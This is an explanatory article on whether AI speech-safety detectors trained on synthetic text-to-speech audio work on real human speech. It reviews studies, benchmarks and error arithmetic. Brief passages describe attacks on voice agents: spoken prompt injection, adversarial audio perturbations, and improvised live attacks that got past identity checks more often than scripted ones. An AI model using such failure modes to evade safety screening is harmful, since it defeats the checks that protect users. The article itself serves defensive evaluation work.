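# Do harm detectors trained on synthetic speech work on real spoken attacks?

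## How speech is screened for harm, and why the training audio is often synthetic

A harm detector for speech is a model that labels a spoken utterance as harmful or safe. Companies use these detectors to screen what people ask AI voice assistants and to catch threats, slurs and bullying in voice chat. Training one takes thousands of labelled recordings of people saying harmful things, and hardly any such recordings are public. Many developers therefore use text-to-speech (TTS) software to read out a written collection of harmful and harmless sentences. A detector trained on this synthetic speech may do very well on similar synthetic speech but not on human speech, depending partly on how the detector works.

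### One request, two detectors

Suppose a man in a moving car says to his phone's assistant, "Tell me how to get into my ex's phone without her knowing."

A cascaded detector transcribes the audio and then classifies the transcript. An, Lee and colleagues (2024) built one for hate speech in *An Investigation Into Explainable Audio Hate Speech Detection*. The speech-recognition program WhisperX writes the transcript, and BERT, a language model that they fine-tuned on labelled sentences, classifies it. A text classifier should catch the request in the car if the transcript is correct. But road noise could drown out one word and blur another, so that the transcript reads "Tell me how to get my next phone without her knowing". A good text classifier will let that pass because it reads as a question about shopping. Real transcripts contain equally small errors. Jung and Choi (2026), in *Analyzing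 Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR–LLM Cascades*, found that a single wrong character in Korean can change what the speaker was asking.

A cascade also loses what a plain transcript doesn't record, such as aggressive tone and raised voices. Annotators marked both separately from toxic words in *MuTox* (Costa-jussà, Coria Meglioli and colleagues, 2024), a collection of labelled human speech in 30 languages.

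An end-to-end detector classifies the audio directly, without transcribing it first. In the version that An and colleagues built, an encoder (a network that turns sound into numbers) called wav2vec 2.0 produces 1,024 numbers for each 25-millisecond slice of the clip, and a small classifier averages over the slices and outputs "hate" or "normal". This avoids transcription errors and lets the detector use tone of voice. Its weak point is that the training audio may not match speech in the car. If every training clip came from clean, evenly paced TTS, the numbers for a hurried voice over road noise may resemble nothing in the training set, which would make the score unreliable. The developer also has no transcript to show which word caused an error.

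Audio-language models, which are large language models that accept audio as input, fall between the two designs. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) compared one of them, Ultravox, with a cascade built on a matching language model, on sorting news stories by topic. When both systems erred, they gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, so a model that produces no intermediate transcript can still make a cascade's mistakes. However, Jung and Choi found that an audio-language model beat a roughly matched cascade on noisy Korean audio.

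### Why real recordings are scarce

Recordings of people's speech are hard to keep and share. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, describes voice data as "inherently biometric personal data" in its *Guidelines 02/2021 on virtual voice assistants* (2021). Under those guidelines, the provider of a voice assistant may process a recording to carry out the user's request, but needs consent to store or access it for any other purpose. Microphones also pick up bystanders who have not consented. *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (2026) notes that a recording can reveal a speaker's identity, health and ethnic origin. Banks and hospitals hold many recorded calls that researchers would like to use, but *How to Leverage Synthetic Speech for LLM-Based ASR Systems?* (Labrak, Sanchez-Cortes and colleagues, 2026) cites legal limits on reusing such calls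 as a reason to turn to synthetic speech. Recordings that were once public can also become harder to obtain. The official website of VoxCeleb, a standard collection for recognising speakers, no longer distributes the source media, according to *VoxTubeS* (2026).

Consent is even harder to get for harmful speech, because someone who threatens a stranger over voice chat has little reason to let the recording be used. An and colleagues avoided this problem by asking ten volunteers to read hateful sentences aloud, after telling them what the sentences contained.

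Most speech is harmless, so annotators also spend most of their labelling hours on harmless clips. For the English part of MuTox, Costa-jussà and colleagues ran a text classifier over existing transcripts to find clips that were likely to be toxic, added others that were likely to be clean, and had people label 20,000 in all. Those clips came to 21 hours of audio, of which 3.4 hours were toxic. Because the selection favoured toxic clips, a random sample of the same length would presumably have contained less toxic speech.

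A company that runs a large voice service can train a detector on its own users' speech. Roblox's *Deploying ML for Voice Safety* (2024) describes how the games platform started with almost no human-labelled audio. It needed thousands of labelled hours per language, which would have taken years to gather, and some harms, such as talk of self-harm, were so rare that its engineers grouped them into a category called "other". They instead labelled the platform's own voice chat by machine, using speech recognition followed by a text filter. Roblox reports training the third version of its detector on 300,000 hours of audio, all from internal voice chat. Large collections of real speech therefore exist, but outside researchers cannot train on them.

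### How a text dataset becomes audio

Labelled text is plentiful by comparison, and the route from text to audio is much the same across projects.

The developer first chooses texts, usually typed sentences that need cleaning up. An and colleagues took theirs from a written hate-speech dataset, expanded the abbreviations, removed the emojis and dropped sentences in other languages. For the test recordings, they also had ChatGPT pick out sentences that a person might plausibly say, which left 695 of 1,779, and then cut the list to 300 by hand. They did not filter their 14,183 training clips this way, so the detector learned largely from written language converted to speech.

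The choice of voices varies far more. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) rendered 1,400 unsafe prompts in a single neutral female voice with an American accent to keep vocal variation from affecting the results. For *Protect*, a safety filter for business use, Avinash, Pareek and Hada (2025) used about 200 short clips of real speakers as reference voices and instructed the TTS model to vary accent, emotion, speaking rate and style.

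Synthesis is automatic, but developers usually check the output. Kang and colleagues (2026), in *AudioGuard*, kept only synthetic clips that sounded natural and intelligible. This rule is sensible, but it also excludes the mumbling and false starts of ordinary talk. Many developers then add noise. Avinash and colleagues mixed in café chatter, traffic and other background sounds at signal-to-noise ratios between 5 and 20 decibels, so the speech had about three to a hundred times the power of the noise. Labrak and colleagues instead added echo measured in real rooms to the synthetic speech.

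Finally, each clip inherits the label of its text. This saves labor because nobody has to listen to the audio, but it also limits what a detector can learn from it. Avinash and colleagues assigned emotions to sentences at random, so an angry reading and a happy reading of the same sentence carry the same label. Training on such clips encourages a detector to ignore anger. They wanted the detector to rely on content rather than surface sound, but they also criticize cascades for discarding tone, and inherited labels can't teach a detector when tone makes speech harmful. The dataset in *Beyond Content* (2026) instead uses synthetic characters chosen because they were likely to sound toxic, so the harm lies in how they speak.

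### What "trained on synthetic speech" leaves out

Few detectors learn about sound from synthetic speech alone. An and colleagues added a hate-speech classifier to wav2vec 2.0, an encoder already trained on large amounts of human speech. AudioGuard detects suspicious voices using an encoder trained on VoxCeleb, which Kang and colleagues by default left unchanged while they trained a small classifier on top of it. *OmniGuard* (Zhu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes all the parameters of Qwen2.5-Omni, a general model for text, images, video and audio.

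In each case, "trained on synthetic speech" describes at most the last stage of training. A frozen encoder keeps whatever it learned from human voices, while full retraining may overwrite some of it. If such a detector works on real people's speech, the earlier training on human recordings may partly explain why.

For cascades, the phrase "trained on synthetic speech" can mean very little. One cascade that An and colleagues tested used WhisperX without further training and a BERT model trained on the original written sentences, so no synthetic audio was used in its training. Synthetic speech can still contribute to a cascade's training indirectly. Kang and colleagues used TTS software to turn their training texts into speech and a recogniser to transcribe it, so that their text classifier would be trained on realistic transcription errors.

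### Counting errors

Word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and added words in a transcript divided by the number of words spoken. In the car, "ex's" became "next" and "into" vanished, so the rate was two errors in twelve words, or 17%. If the recogniser had dropped "tell me" instead, the rate would have been the same, but the request would still have been plainly harmful. Word error rate is therefore only a loose guide to how well a cascaded detector will work. For scale, the recogniser that Labrak and colleagues trained entirely on real bank calls had a word error rate of 8.68% on other calls of the same kind.

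Recall is the share of harmful clips a detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of safe clips it flags. If 50 of 1,000 clips are harmful, and the detector flags 40 of those and 19 of the 950 safe ones, its recall is 80% and its false positive rate is 2%. Neither number means much alone, since a detector can reach 100% recall by flagging every clip or a 0% false positive rate by flagging none. Roblox's *Upgrading Our Voice Safety Classifier With 22 New Languages* (2026) reports 61% recall at a 1% false positive rate.

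Many papers report F1 instead, which combines recall with precision, the share of flags that are correct. F1 scores from two test sets are hard to compare because F1 also depends on the share of clips that are harmful. The detector above has an F1 of 73% on its 1,000 clips. On a service where one clip in a thousand is harmful, the same recall and false positive rate would give it an F1 of 7%, because in 100,000 clips it would catch 80 of the 100 harmful ones and wrongly flag 1,998 safe ones.

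### Splitting the transfer gap

The transfer gap is a detector's error rate on real speech minus its error rate on synthetic speech. Real and synthetic test sets usually differ in two respects at once, however: people say other things than the dataset's sentences, and they say them in human voices, through whatever microphone and line they have. A third test set separates the two. Transcribe the real recordings by hand, have TTS software read the transcripts, and run the detector on the result. Write E(words, voices) for the error rate, with "synthetic words" as shorthand for the dataset's sentences even where a person typed them. Adding and subtracting the middle term gives:

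Transfer gap = [E(real words, real voices) − E(real words, synthetic voices)] + [E(real words, synthetic voices) − E(synthetic words, synthetic voices)]

The first bracket holds the words fixed, so it measures voice shift and channel shift (the effect of the microphone, room and line). The second measures wording shift, because the wording changes while the voices stay fixed. The equation is exact because the middle term cancels.

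As a made-up example, suppose a detector's error rate, the share of harmful clips it misses, is 10% on the dataset's sentences in synthetic voices, 22% on real attackers' words in synthetic voices, and 30% on the attackers' own recordings. The gap between the first and last rates is 20 percentage points. Wording accounts for 12 of those points, and voice and channel account for the other 8. A developer with these results would do better to collect more realistic sentences than to buy a better voice generator.

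Making synthetic twins of real recordings is practical. Labrak and colleagues made them for 26,457 utterances from bank calls, though they used them to train a speech recogniser, not to test a harm detector. An automatic naturalness score gave the real calls 2.08 and the synthetic versions 4.36. Telephone audio is rough, so the sound quality of the calls would contribute considerably to any difference measured between the real and synthetic voices in these pairs.

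Without the split, a fall in scores is easy to misread. In *GuardReasoner-Omni*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report an F1 of 99.95% for their larger detector on Jailbreak-AudioBench, which consists of written attack prompts turned into speech, and 45.43% on MuTox's human speech. The difference can't be put down to human voices alone, because the people in MuTox also say different things, its annotators used their own definition of toxicity, and only about a sixth of its English clips are toxic, which lowers F1 by itself. The detector was also trained on data from both collections, so the comparison is not a clean test of whether a detector trained on synthetic speech works on real speech.

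### Four kinds of test audio

Synthetic speech is the easiest test, especially when it comes from the same software as the training clips. Zhu and colleagues tested OmniGuard partly on a written safety dataset, which they converted to speech with the same kind of pipeline as their training audio. This design keeps voice shift and channel shift close to zero, so a high score cannot rule out a large transfer gap.

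Read speech uses human voices but keeps the dataset's script. An and colleagues recorded ten volunteers in silent surroundings, reading the same 300 sentences that the TTS software had spoken. Comparing the two sets of recordings isolates the effect of the voice, with little interference from the channel. This comparison measures voice shift on the dataset's words, whereas the equation above measures it on real words. The two figures agree only if a human voice degrades detection equally on both.

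Deployed detectors have to handle spontaneous speech, which can differ from their training audio in several ways at once. Read speech is a poor substitute for it. *Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition for a Dysarthric and Tracheostomic Speaker* (2026) cites earlier evidence that read sentences differ substantially from real conversation. The study tried a compromise in which the speaker repeats scripted lines as one side of a dialogue with a synthetic partner. A dataset labeled "human speech" can contain either read or spontaneous speech. MuTox, for example, draws partly on Common Voice, whose volunteers read sentences from a screen, and partly on speech gathered from the web.

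Deliberately manipulated audio is speech that someone has altered to defeat a detector or the AI system behind it. For example, an attacker may change the pitch or add an adversarial perturbation, a computed change that listeners may barely notice. The original clip can be synthetic or human. Error rates on manipulated audio depend on how hard the attacker tries, and a detector that withstands altered synthetic clips may still fail on an ordinary recording of someone talking in a car.

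## Direct tests: trained on synthetic speech, tested on human recordings

Only two published studies come close to testing a harm detector trained on synthetic speech on real recordings, with opposite results. An and colleagues found that their hate-speech detectors labelled sentences read aloud by volunteers as accurately as TTS versions of the same sentences. In *RoboKA*, Choudhury, Kumar and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on synthetic phone calls and tested them on real ones, and the audio-only detectors caught fewer than half of the unwanted calls. Those real calls also differed from the synthetic ones in wording, phone line and sometimes language, whereas An and colleagues changed only the voice.

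### Hate speech read aloud in quiet rooms

An and colleagues built the AudioHateXplain dataset from written sentences in which annotators had marked the words that made them hateful. A single text-to-speech system, FastSpeech, generated audio for 14,183 of the sentences for training and 300 others for testing. Ten volunteers also read the test sentences aloud, about 30 each. Their recordings averaged 10.5 seconds per sentence, compared with 9.0 for the synthetic ones.

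The study compares three detectors. One is an end-to-end model trained on the synthetic audio. The other two are cascades that transcribe speech with WhisperX and then classify the text. One cascade's classifier was trained on the original written sentences, and the other's on WhisperX transcripts of the synthetic clips. Each detector labels the whole clip and marks, in 10-millisecond steps, the stretches that make it hateful. The overlap score for the marking task is the time that is both marked and truly hateful, divided by the time that is either. If a slur lasts from 1.0 to 1.5 seconds and the detector marks 1.25 to 1.75, the score is 0.25 seconds divided by 0.75 seconds, or 33%.

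| Detector | Test voice | Whole-clip accuracy (%) | Overlap (%) | Recall of hateful time (%) | Precision of marked time (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end | Synthetic | 71.02 | 21.16 | 43.69 | 43.00 |
| End-to-end | Human | 71.43 | 19.59 | 28.03 | 56.92 |
| Cascade, trained on written text | Synthetic | 75.00 | 19.23 | 37.57 | 42.22 |
| Cascade, trained on written text | Human | 77.00 | 14.20 | 33.34 | 32.59 |
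| Cascade, trained on transcripts | Synthetic | 74.00 | 18.25 | 36.53 | 41.62 |
| Cascade, trained on transcripts | Human | 74.66 | 15.99 | 40.26 | 31.95 |

All three detectors labelled whole clips slightly more accurately in human voices than in synthetic ones, so the measured transfer gap is just below zero. They did worse on human voices at marking the hateful stretches within clips. The end-to-end detector marked about the right amount of synthetic speech but only about half the right amount of human speech (the ratios of marked time to truly hateful time, calculated as recall divided by precision, are 1.02 and 0.49). A lower threshold might recover some of the lost recall, but An and colleagues don't report testing this. The cascades marked roughly the right amount of human speech, but a larger share of it than in synthetic speech wasn't hateful.

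Transcription also got worse, with WhisperX's word error rate rising from 8.45% on synthetic voices to 17.53% on human ones, and from 18.33% to 30.31% on the words that annotators had marked as hateful. Synthetic speech may be easier to transcribe. The volunteers recorded in silence, so background noise can't explain the rise, and An and colleagues had not tuned WhisperX to the synthetic voice. In *Zero-Shot Voice Cloning for Synthetic Data Augmentation in Children's ASR* (2026), a recogniser trained only on real children's speech also did better on synthetic speech, with a word error rate of 13.1% on one set of real recordings and 4.3% on its synthetic counterpart.

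### How a label survives a garbled word

A cascade can lose nearly a third of the hateful words and still label clips as well as before, because the classifier needs only enough evidence somewhere in the sentence. Suppose a hateful sentence contains two slurs. At its measured error rates, WhisperX would get both wrong about 9% of the time on human voices and 3% on synthetic voices, if the errors are independent. In most such sentences, at least one slur still reaches the text classifier, along with most of the other words. Transcription errors can even help. A classifier that wrongly flags a harmless sentence because it names an ethnic group will label it correctly if WhisperX garbles the name.

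Marking the hateful stretch leaves less room for error. In one of An and colleagues' examples, WhisperX transcribed an ethnic slur as "cake", so the cascade had no slur in the transcript to mark. Wrong timing was a smaller cause, since giving the transcript-trained cascade the true time of every word raised its overlap on human voices only from 15.99% to 17.48%.

Labeling a whole clip is also easier for the end-to-end detector than marking the hateful stretches within it. To label a clip, the detector averages over all the slices, about 500 for a ten-second recording, so weak evidence in several places can add up. A separate classifier marks the hateful stretches by scoring each slice alone. If human voices lower every slice's score a little, many slices will drop below the threshold, while the average may stay above it.

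The label is enough for a filter that blocks whole requests, but a voice-chat service also needs to locate the harmful speech if it is to mute a slur or show a moderator where to listen. Averaging also suits single-sentence clips better than longer recordings, because in a minute of ordinary talk with one threat, the harmless slices would far outnumber the threatening ones and could pull the average down.

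### What 300 clips can hide

An and colleagues give no margins of error, but we can estimate them from the size of the test set. The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n clips is √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.714 and n = 300, that is 2.6 percentage points, so the 95% margin is about 5 points either way. *Before the Warning Comes Too Late* (Vo, Dinh and colleagues, 2026) reports an accuracy of 97.2% for a scam-call detector tested on 320 synthetic calls, with an interval from 95.3% to 98.8% based on resampling the test set 10,000 times. That interval is narrower because scores close to 100% vary less.

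The human and synthetic recordings use the same sentences, so the comparison between them is more precise than it would be if the two scores were independent. When the scores are nearly equal, the standard error of their difference is about √(d/n), where n is the number of sentences and d is the share that the detector gets right in one voice and wrong in the other. An and colleagues don't report d. If it was 10%, the 95% margin is 3.6 points, and if it was 20%, the margin is 5.1 points. The end-to-end detector scored 0.4 points higher on human voices, but with these margins the true difference could be a loss of three to five points or a gain of about the same size.

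Even that is optimistic, because 30 clips from one reader aren't 30 independent trials. If a detector does better on some readers than others, so that results on the same reader's clips have a correlation of just 0.05, the margin of error on the human score grows from 5 points to 8. The test can still rule out a 20-point drop in whole-clip accuracy under these conditions. An and colleagues would have needed roughly 1,000 to 2,000 sentences, and many more readers, to measure the difference to within two points. The end-to-end detector's drop of almost 16 points in recall of hateful time is probably too large to be chance, but its 1.6-point drop in overlap could easily be chance.

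Accuracy could also stay steady if a detector missed more hateful clips but flagged fewer harmless ones. This can be checked for the cascades, because their published accuracy, precision, recall and F1 all fit a test set with 109 clips of one class and 191 of the other. If that is the split, the cascade trained on written text classified 72 of the 109 and 159 of the 191 correctly in human voices, compared with 73 and 152 in synthetic voices. The scores don't show which class is hateful, but the cascade did not do much worse on either class in human voices.

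The same arithmetic doesn't work for the end-to-end detector, because 71.43% of 300 clips is not a whole number and the detector's precision is too high for a 109–191 split. An and colleagues may have averaged over batches or scored a different set of clips. Either way, this detector could have missed more hate in human voices, offset by fewer false alarms. That would match its more cautious marking of hateful stretches.

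### Only the end-to-end detector tests the claim

An and colleagues conclude that models trained on TTS audio "can also be used for real human voices". Their best detector, the cascade trained on written text, doesn't support this conclusion, because neither of its parts was trained on synthetic audio. The other cascade's classifier was trained on WhisperX transcripts of synthetic speech, so the speech could affect it only through transcription errors. On human voices, it scored 2.3 points below the classifier trained on written text, a difference of seven clips. An and colleagues suggest that it overfit to those errors, but a gap that small could also be due to chance.

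That leaves the end-to-end detector, and two things weaken its result. An and colleagues appear to have trained only the small classifiers on top of wav2vec 2.0, so much of the detector's ability to handle human voices may come from the encoder's earlier training. The detector was also weak to begin with, so its accuracy had little room to fall when the voice changed. If the test set does have the 109–191 split, giving every clip the more common label would score 64%, only about seven points below the detector.

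The study lacks the most useful comparison, which would be with a detector trained on human recordings. If training on 14,183 sentences read by people had produced an accuracy of 72%, synthetic speech would look like a good substitute, but at 85% it would look like a poor one. Equal scores on two test sets don't show how well a detector trained on human recordings would have done.

The study also can't measure wording shift, because both tests used the same sentences, but another of its results suggests that the choice of sentences may matter. In a comparison of training methods, An and colleagues report 76.2% accuracy for the end-to-end detector on a test set they don't name. If that was the full set of synthetic test sentences, accuracy was about five points lower on the 300 selected sentences, with no measurable further drop when human voices replaced synthetic ones.

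Finally, volunteers reading insults aloud in a quiet room aren't insulting anyone, whereas real abuse can come with shouting or laughter. Emotion is a particular worry because *On the Emotion Understanding of Synthesized Speech* (2026) found that classifiers trained to recognise emotion in synthetic speech did poorly on real speech. So the result supports a narrower conclusion than An and colleagues draw, namely that a modest detector trained on one synthetic voice kept most or all of its whole-clip accuracy when people read similar sentences clearly.

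### Real robocalls

Choudhury and colleagues trained their detectors to separate unwanted robocalls, which are automated phone calls that play a recorded or synthetic message, from legitimate ones. They took scripts based on an Indian collection of fraud calls and had ChatGPT rewrite them to add pressure, such as urgency or a tone of authority. They converted the scripts to audio using four text-to-speech systems and 14 voices, some cloned from celebrities. To imitate a phone line, they removed frequencies outside 300 to 3,400 hertz and added light white noise. Five annotators removed poor clips, leaving 1,200 unwanted and 1,202 legitimate calls.

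The real test used 1,378 unwanted robocalls from a US Federal Trade Commission collection, none of which were in the training data. Three other tests used synthetic calls: a random fifth of them, calls with emotions missing from the training set, and calls from a TTS system missing from it. The table shows results for detectors built on the audio encoder HuBERT and the text encoder BERT. For the synthetic tests, the score is recall averaged over unwanted and legitimate calls, so guessing would give about 50%. For the real test, it is the share of unwanted calls detected.

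| Detector | Random fifth (%) | Unseen emotion (%) | Unseen TTS system (%) | Real unwanted calls caught (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio only | 99.31 | 54.47 | 59.03 | 45.88 |
| Transcript only | 99.25 | 65.03 | 60.02 | 58.13 |
| Both, combined by a standard method | 99.66 | 67.88 | 62.71 | 67.21 |
| Both, combined by RoboKA | 99.78 | 76.52 | 80.34 | 81.74 |

The audio-only detector scored almost perfectly on a random fifth of the synthetic calls but missed more than half of the real ones. Choudhury and colleagues also tried two other audio encoders, Wav2Vec2 and WavLM, which detected 46% and 47% of the real calls. With 1,378 calls, the margin of error is under three points, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the low detection rates.

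Human voices may not be the explanation either. The audio-only detector had already fallen to 59% on a TTS system that wasn't in its training data, which suggests that it had learned how particular TTS systems sound. The transcript-only detector fell almost as far in that test, even though a transcript doesn't record what a voice sounds like. Perhaps the scripts differed between TTS systems, or Whisper, which produced the transcripts, made different errors on each. Either way, the near-perfect scores on the random fifth were a poor guide to performance on both other synthetic calls and real ones.

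The real calls also differ from the training calls in too many ways to tell which difference hurt detection. Their scripts came from actual callers, they had passed through real phone networks, and some were in Mandarin, whereas the training calls were in English. Some of the voices may also be synthetic, because real robocallers use TTS too. In terms of the transfer gap equation, this test combines wording shift, voice shift and channel shift, and adds a change of language.

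RoboKA, the method Choudhury and colleagues propose, did much better on the real calls. It trains the detector to give the audio and transcript of the same call similar representations, then combines them with a Kolmogorov–Arnold network, a type of neural network that learns a separate curve for each connection. Its best version, which pairs HuBERT with the text encoder RoBERTa, caught 82.21% of the real calls. But the collection contains no legitimate calls, so this test can't measure the false positive rate on real audio. The test on unseen TTS systems did include legitimate calls, so RoboKA's gain there is better evidence that it can distinguish them from harmful ones.

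The lack of legitimate calls also makes it impossible to measure a true transfer gap, which requires the same kind of error rate for synthetic speech and human recordings. The drop for audio-only detectors is still hard to dismiss, because they missed more than half of the calls they were meant to catch, and a low false positive rate would not make up for that.

### The tests that are missing

No published study appears to have run a direct test on harmful requests to AI assistants, spoken prompt injection (instructions hidden in audio to hijack an AI system), or scam calls between two people.

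For scam calls, the obstacle to direct tests is access to real recordings. *TeleAntiFraud-28k* (2025), a large Chinese dataset, includes some material derived from real phone recordings, but *Vishing-Tactics-Bench* (2026), which builds on it, says that only the synthetic parts are public and leaves validation on real calls to future work. Vo and colleagues used TeleAntiFraud-28k as a second benchmark for their scam-call detector, but they trained on its Mandarin calls before testing on them, so the result doesn't show transfer from their synthetic English calls. *It Warned Me Just at the Right Moment* (2025) uses both real and synthetic scam calls, but as transcripts.

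Studies of attacks on voice assistants offer indirect evidence. *From Text to Voice* (2026) tests voice agents (AI systems that carry out spoken instructions) with TTS audio, which it treats as an "optimistic deployment proxy", assuming spontaneous speech will be harder. The difference may be small for speech read from a script. In *Hearing is Believing?* (2026), three people read out 100 maths questions, and two audio-language models answered them about as well as the TTS versions. One model scored 95.67% on the human recordings and 95.00% on TTS, and the other scored 49% and 47%.

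In *Aegis* (2026), three people improvised live attacks on voice agents, with a goal and ten turns of conversation. They got past identity checks more often than scripted TTS attacks did, which the study attributes to improvisation. They did better on some of the other four kinds of attack and worse on others. The study had only three attackers and did not test a harm detector. But if attackers succeed by adapting what they say during the conversation, a test in which volunteers read the original script will miss that effect.

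Researchers could run a much better direct test on hate speech with data that already exist. For *SynHate*, Ranjan, Pipariya and colleagues (2025) took real clips from MuTox and from ADIMA, a collection of abusive and harmless speech in Indian languages, and used TTS software to speak the transcripts. They trained their models on real and synthetic clips together, as *Beyond Content* does, so their scores don't show how well a detector trained only on synthetic speech would work. But researchers could use the same files to train one detector on only the synthetic clips and another on only the real ones, then test both on real speech. The MuTox part of the test set alone has 767 real hateful clips, many of them unprompted speech.

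Such a test would provide the comparison that An and colleagues lacked, and it might show that training on real speech has limits too. Ranjan and colleagues trained a model on MuTox clips, both real and synthetic. It classified MuTox test clips as real or synthetic and hateful or normal with 85.4% accuracy, but its accuracy was about 50% on ADIMA's clips, which are longer and mostly in other languages.

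## Detectors trained and tested on synthetic speech

Developers without human recordings usually test a detector on synthetic speech held out from training. Recent detectors do well on these tests, but when the same program produced both the training and the test clips, a high score shows only that the detector can find harmful wording in that program's voices. Using human recordings doesn't solve this by itself. VoiceSHIELD-Small, a detector trained and tested on studio recordings of actors, classified 99% of its test clips correctly, but its developers can't say how well it would work over a phone line.

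### Protect: one speech generator for training and testing

Avinash and colleagues built Protect on Gemma-3n, a small Google model that accepts text, images and audio. They kept the model's original weights fixed and trained a small add-on for each of four harms: toxicity, sexism, privacy violations and prompt injection.

Avinash and colleagues made the audio with CosyVoice 2, a text-to-speech model that imitates a reference clip and follows a written instruction about delivery. They gave it written examples and instructions drawn from a grid of settings. One instruction asked for a British accent, a happy tone, a very fast pace and a "mysterious" style. CosyVoice 2 can also add laughter and breaths at marked points in a text, but they didn't use this feature because the marks were hard to place reliably in so many different texts.

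The grid has far more variety than An and colleagues' training data, which uses a single voice. But one program generated every voice in the grid, so a fearful American voice and a calm British one may share the same unusually clear consonants or evenly spaced pauses.

Avinash and colleagues report no test on human speech. They converted the written test examples to audio with the same pipeline as the training examples, and they don't mention reserving any voices for testing. They compared Protect with other detectors only on text, so they haven't shown that its lead over most of them holds for audio. The table shows F1 on harmful examples before and after training, for the version of Protect that outputs only a label.

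| Harm | Text, before (%) | Text, after (%) | Audio, before (%) | Audio, after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 72.30 | 82.73 | 58.90 | 76.67 |
| Sexism | 87.10 | 92.68 | 85.40 | 91.80 |
| Privacy violations | 65.20 | 69.26 | 50.50 | 60.40 |
| Prompt injection | 90.08 | 96.61 | 86.10 | 95.04 |

The text and audio tests contain almost exactly the same sentences with the same labels, so comparing them shows how much scores drop when the input is audio instead of text. After training, the drop is about one point for sexism and nine for privacy violations. Privacy violations often depend on an exact name or number, which may be harder to make out than an insult.

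Training also raised F1 more on audio than on text for all four harms. For toxicity, F1 rose 18 points on audio and 10 on text. Audio started lower and had more room to improve, but some of the extra gain may come from learning traits specific to CosyVoice 2 speech. If so, that part of the gain would shrink or disappear on human voices.

Protect's audio scores also depend on uncertain labels that were based on written text. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model, reviewed the written examples, including those in the test set, and changed 21% of the labels, nearly always from harmful to harmless. Avinash and colleagues checked samples of these changes before copying the final labels to the audio.

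### What a matched test can't measure

Protect's audio test measures the detector's error rate on synthetic speech, but the transfer gap also depends on its error rate on real speech. Testing on ten times as many CosyVoice 2 clips would make the synthetic error rate more precise, but the real error rate, and therefore the gap, would still be unknown. For example, if CosyVoice 2 pronounces the ends of words more clearly than most people do, the detector could come to rely on that clarity. It would then do well on CosyVoice 2 clips, and the weakness would show up only in tests on recordings of people.

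An experiment on children's speech shows how large the hidden difference can be. *Zero-Shot Voice Cloning for Synthetic Data Augmentation in Children's ASR* trained one copy of Whisper-small, an existing speech recogniser, on cloned children's voices and another on real recordings from the same collection. The table shows their word error rates.

| Recogniser | Cloned voices (%) | Real children (%) |
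|---|---|---|
| Before extra training | 7.7 | 19.8 |
| Trained on cloned voices | 2.1 | 16.4 |
| Trained on real recordings | 4.4 | 8.8 |

Training on cloned voices removed 73% of the errors on cloned voices but only 17% of the errors on real children's voices. The recogniser trained on cloned voices did better than the other trained recogniser on the synthetic test, but made almost twice as many errors on real children. A developer who had only the synthetic test would therefore choose the worse recogniser. The test voices were cloned from children whose voices weren't in the training set, so holding out voices for testing doesn't solve the problem if the same program generates them all.

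These systems are speech recognisers, and children's voices may be harder to imitate than adults', so the difference could be smaller for a harm detector used by adults. The wrong ranking is still a concern for anyone choosing between harm detectors by their scores on synthetic speech.

A developer with no human recordings can at least test the detector on speech from a TTS system not used in training. In Choudhury and colleagues' robocall study, that change alone cut the audio-only detector's score from 99% to 59%. A detector that fails such a test probably depends too much on its training voices. Passing is less informative, because both TTS systems can produce clearer speech than people do.

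Recordings of people reading harmful sentences can also be collected. For *RedVox* (2026), a multilingual safety test for speech models, participants recorded themselves reading such sentences aloud. Researchers could use clips like these, together with harmless recordings made in the same way, to test how well Protect handles human voices, at least when people are reading.

### AudioGuard: who is speaking and what they say

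Some speech is harmful because of a combination of voice and words, such as sexual content in a child's voice or false news in a cloned politician's voice. Kang and colleagues designed AudioGuard to check the two separately and then combine the results.

A classifier called SoundGuard scores the audio for the voices of more than 6,000 public figures, for a child's voice, and for sounds such as gunfire and screams. At the same time, the recogniser Whisper-Large-v3 transcribes the speech. TextGuard, a version of Google's Gemma 3 language model trained for this task, then scores the transcript for 15 categories of harm. A rule combines the two sets of scores, for example:

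Block if s(child's voice) ≥ 0.5 and c(sexual content) ≥ 0.5

Here s is a score from SoundGuard and c is a score from TextGuard. The rule would trigger at s = 0.8 and c = 0.7 but not at s = 0.4 and c = 0.99, although the developer could add another rule for the words alone. Rules like this are easy to inspect, and a developer can change them without retraining either classifier.

AudioGuard's fixed thresholds could make it less accurate on human speech. On AudioSafetyBench, the test collection that Kang and colleagues built, AudioGuard's average accuracy was 0.866 with all thresholds at 0.5, 0.809 at 0.7 and 0.404 at 0.9. If human voices lowered every score by 0.2, that would have the same effect as raising the thresholds from 0.5 to 0.7. A developer with recordings of people could notice the change and reset the thresholds.

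### Where AudioGuard's lead comes from

Kang and colleagues compared AudioGuard with several audio-language models, of which Google's Gemini 3 did best. They tested the systems on three parts of AudioSafetyBench and four outside collections. In the first two columns of figures below, a clip with speech counts as correct only if the system gets both the voice or sound and the content right. The last two columns count only whether it correctly judges the words as safe or unsafe.

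| Test set | AudioGuard, both | Gemini 3, both | AudioGuard, words | Gemini 3, words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AudioSafetyBench: speech | 0.832 | 0.357 | 0.936 | 0.934 |
| AudioSafetyBench: other sounds | 0.876 | 0.749 | – | – |
| AudioSafetyBench: ElevenLabs voices | 0.890 | 0.732 | 0.959 | 0.902 |
| Nemotron Content Safety Audio | 0.913 | 0.900 | 0.862 | 0.723 |
| Jailbreak-AudioBench | 0.893 | 0.862 | 0.895 | 0.902 |
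| Omni-SafetyBench | 0.743 | 0.680 | 0.849 | 0.849 |
| AdvWave (adversarial perturbations) | 0.953 | 0.900 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Average | 0.871 | 0.740 | | |

AudioGuard's average is 13 points higher than Gemini 3's, but most of that lead comes from its developers' own collection, AudioSafetyBench. AudioGuard leads by 25 points on the three parts of that collection and by four on the outside collections. On the speech part, the two systems judge the words almost equally well but differ in identifying the speaker, which SoundGuard does correctly for 83% of clips and Gemini 3 for 36%. Gemini 3 had to answer in an exact format, so some correct identifications may have counted as errors.

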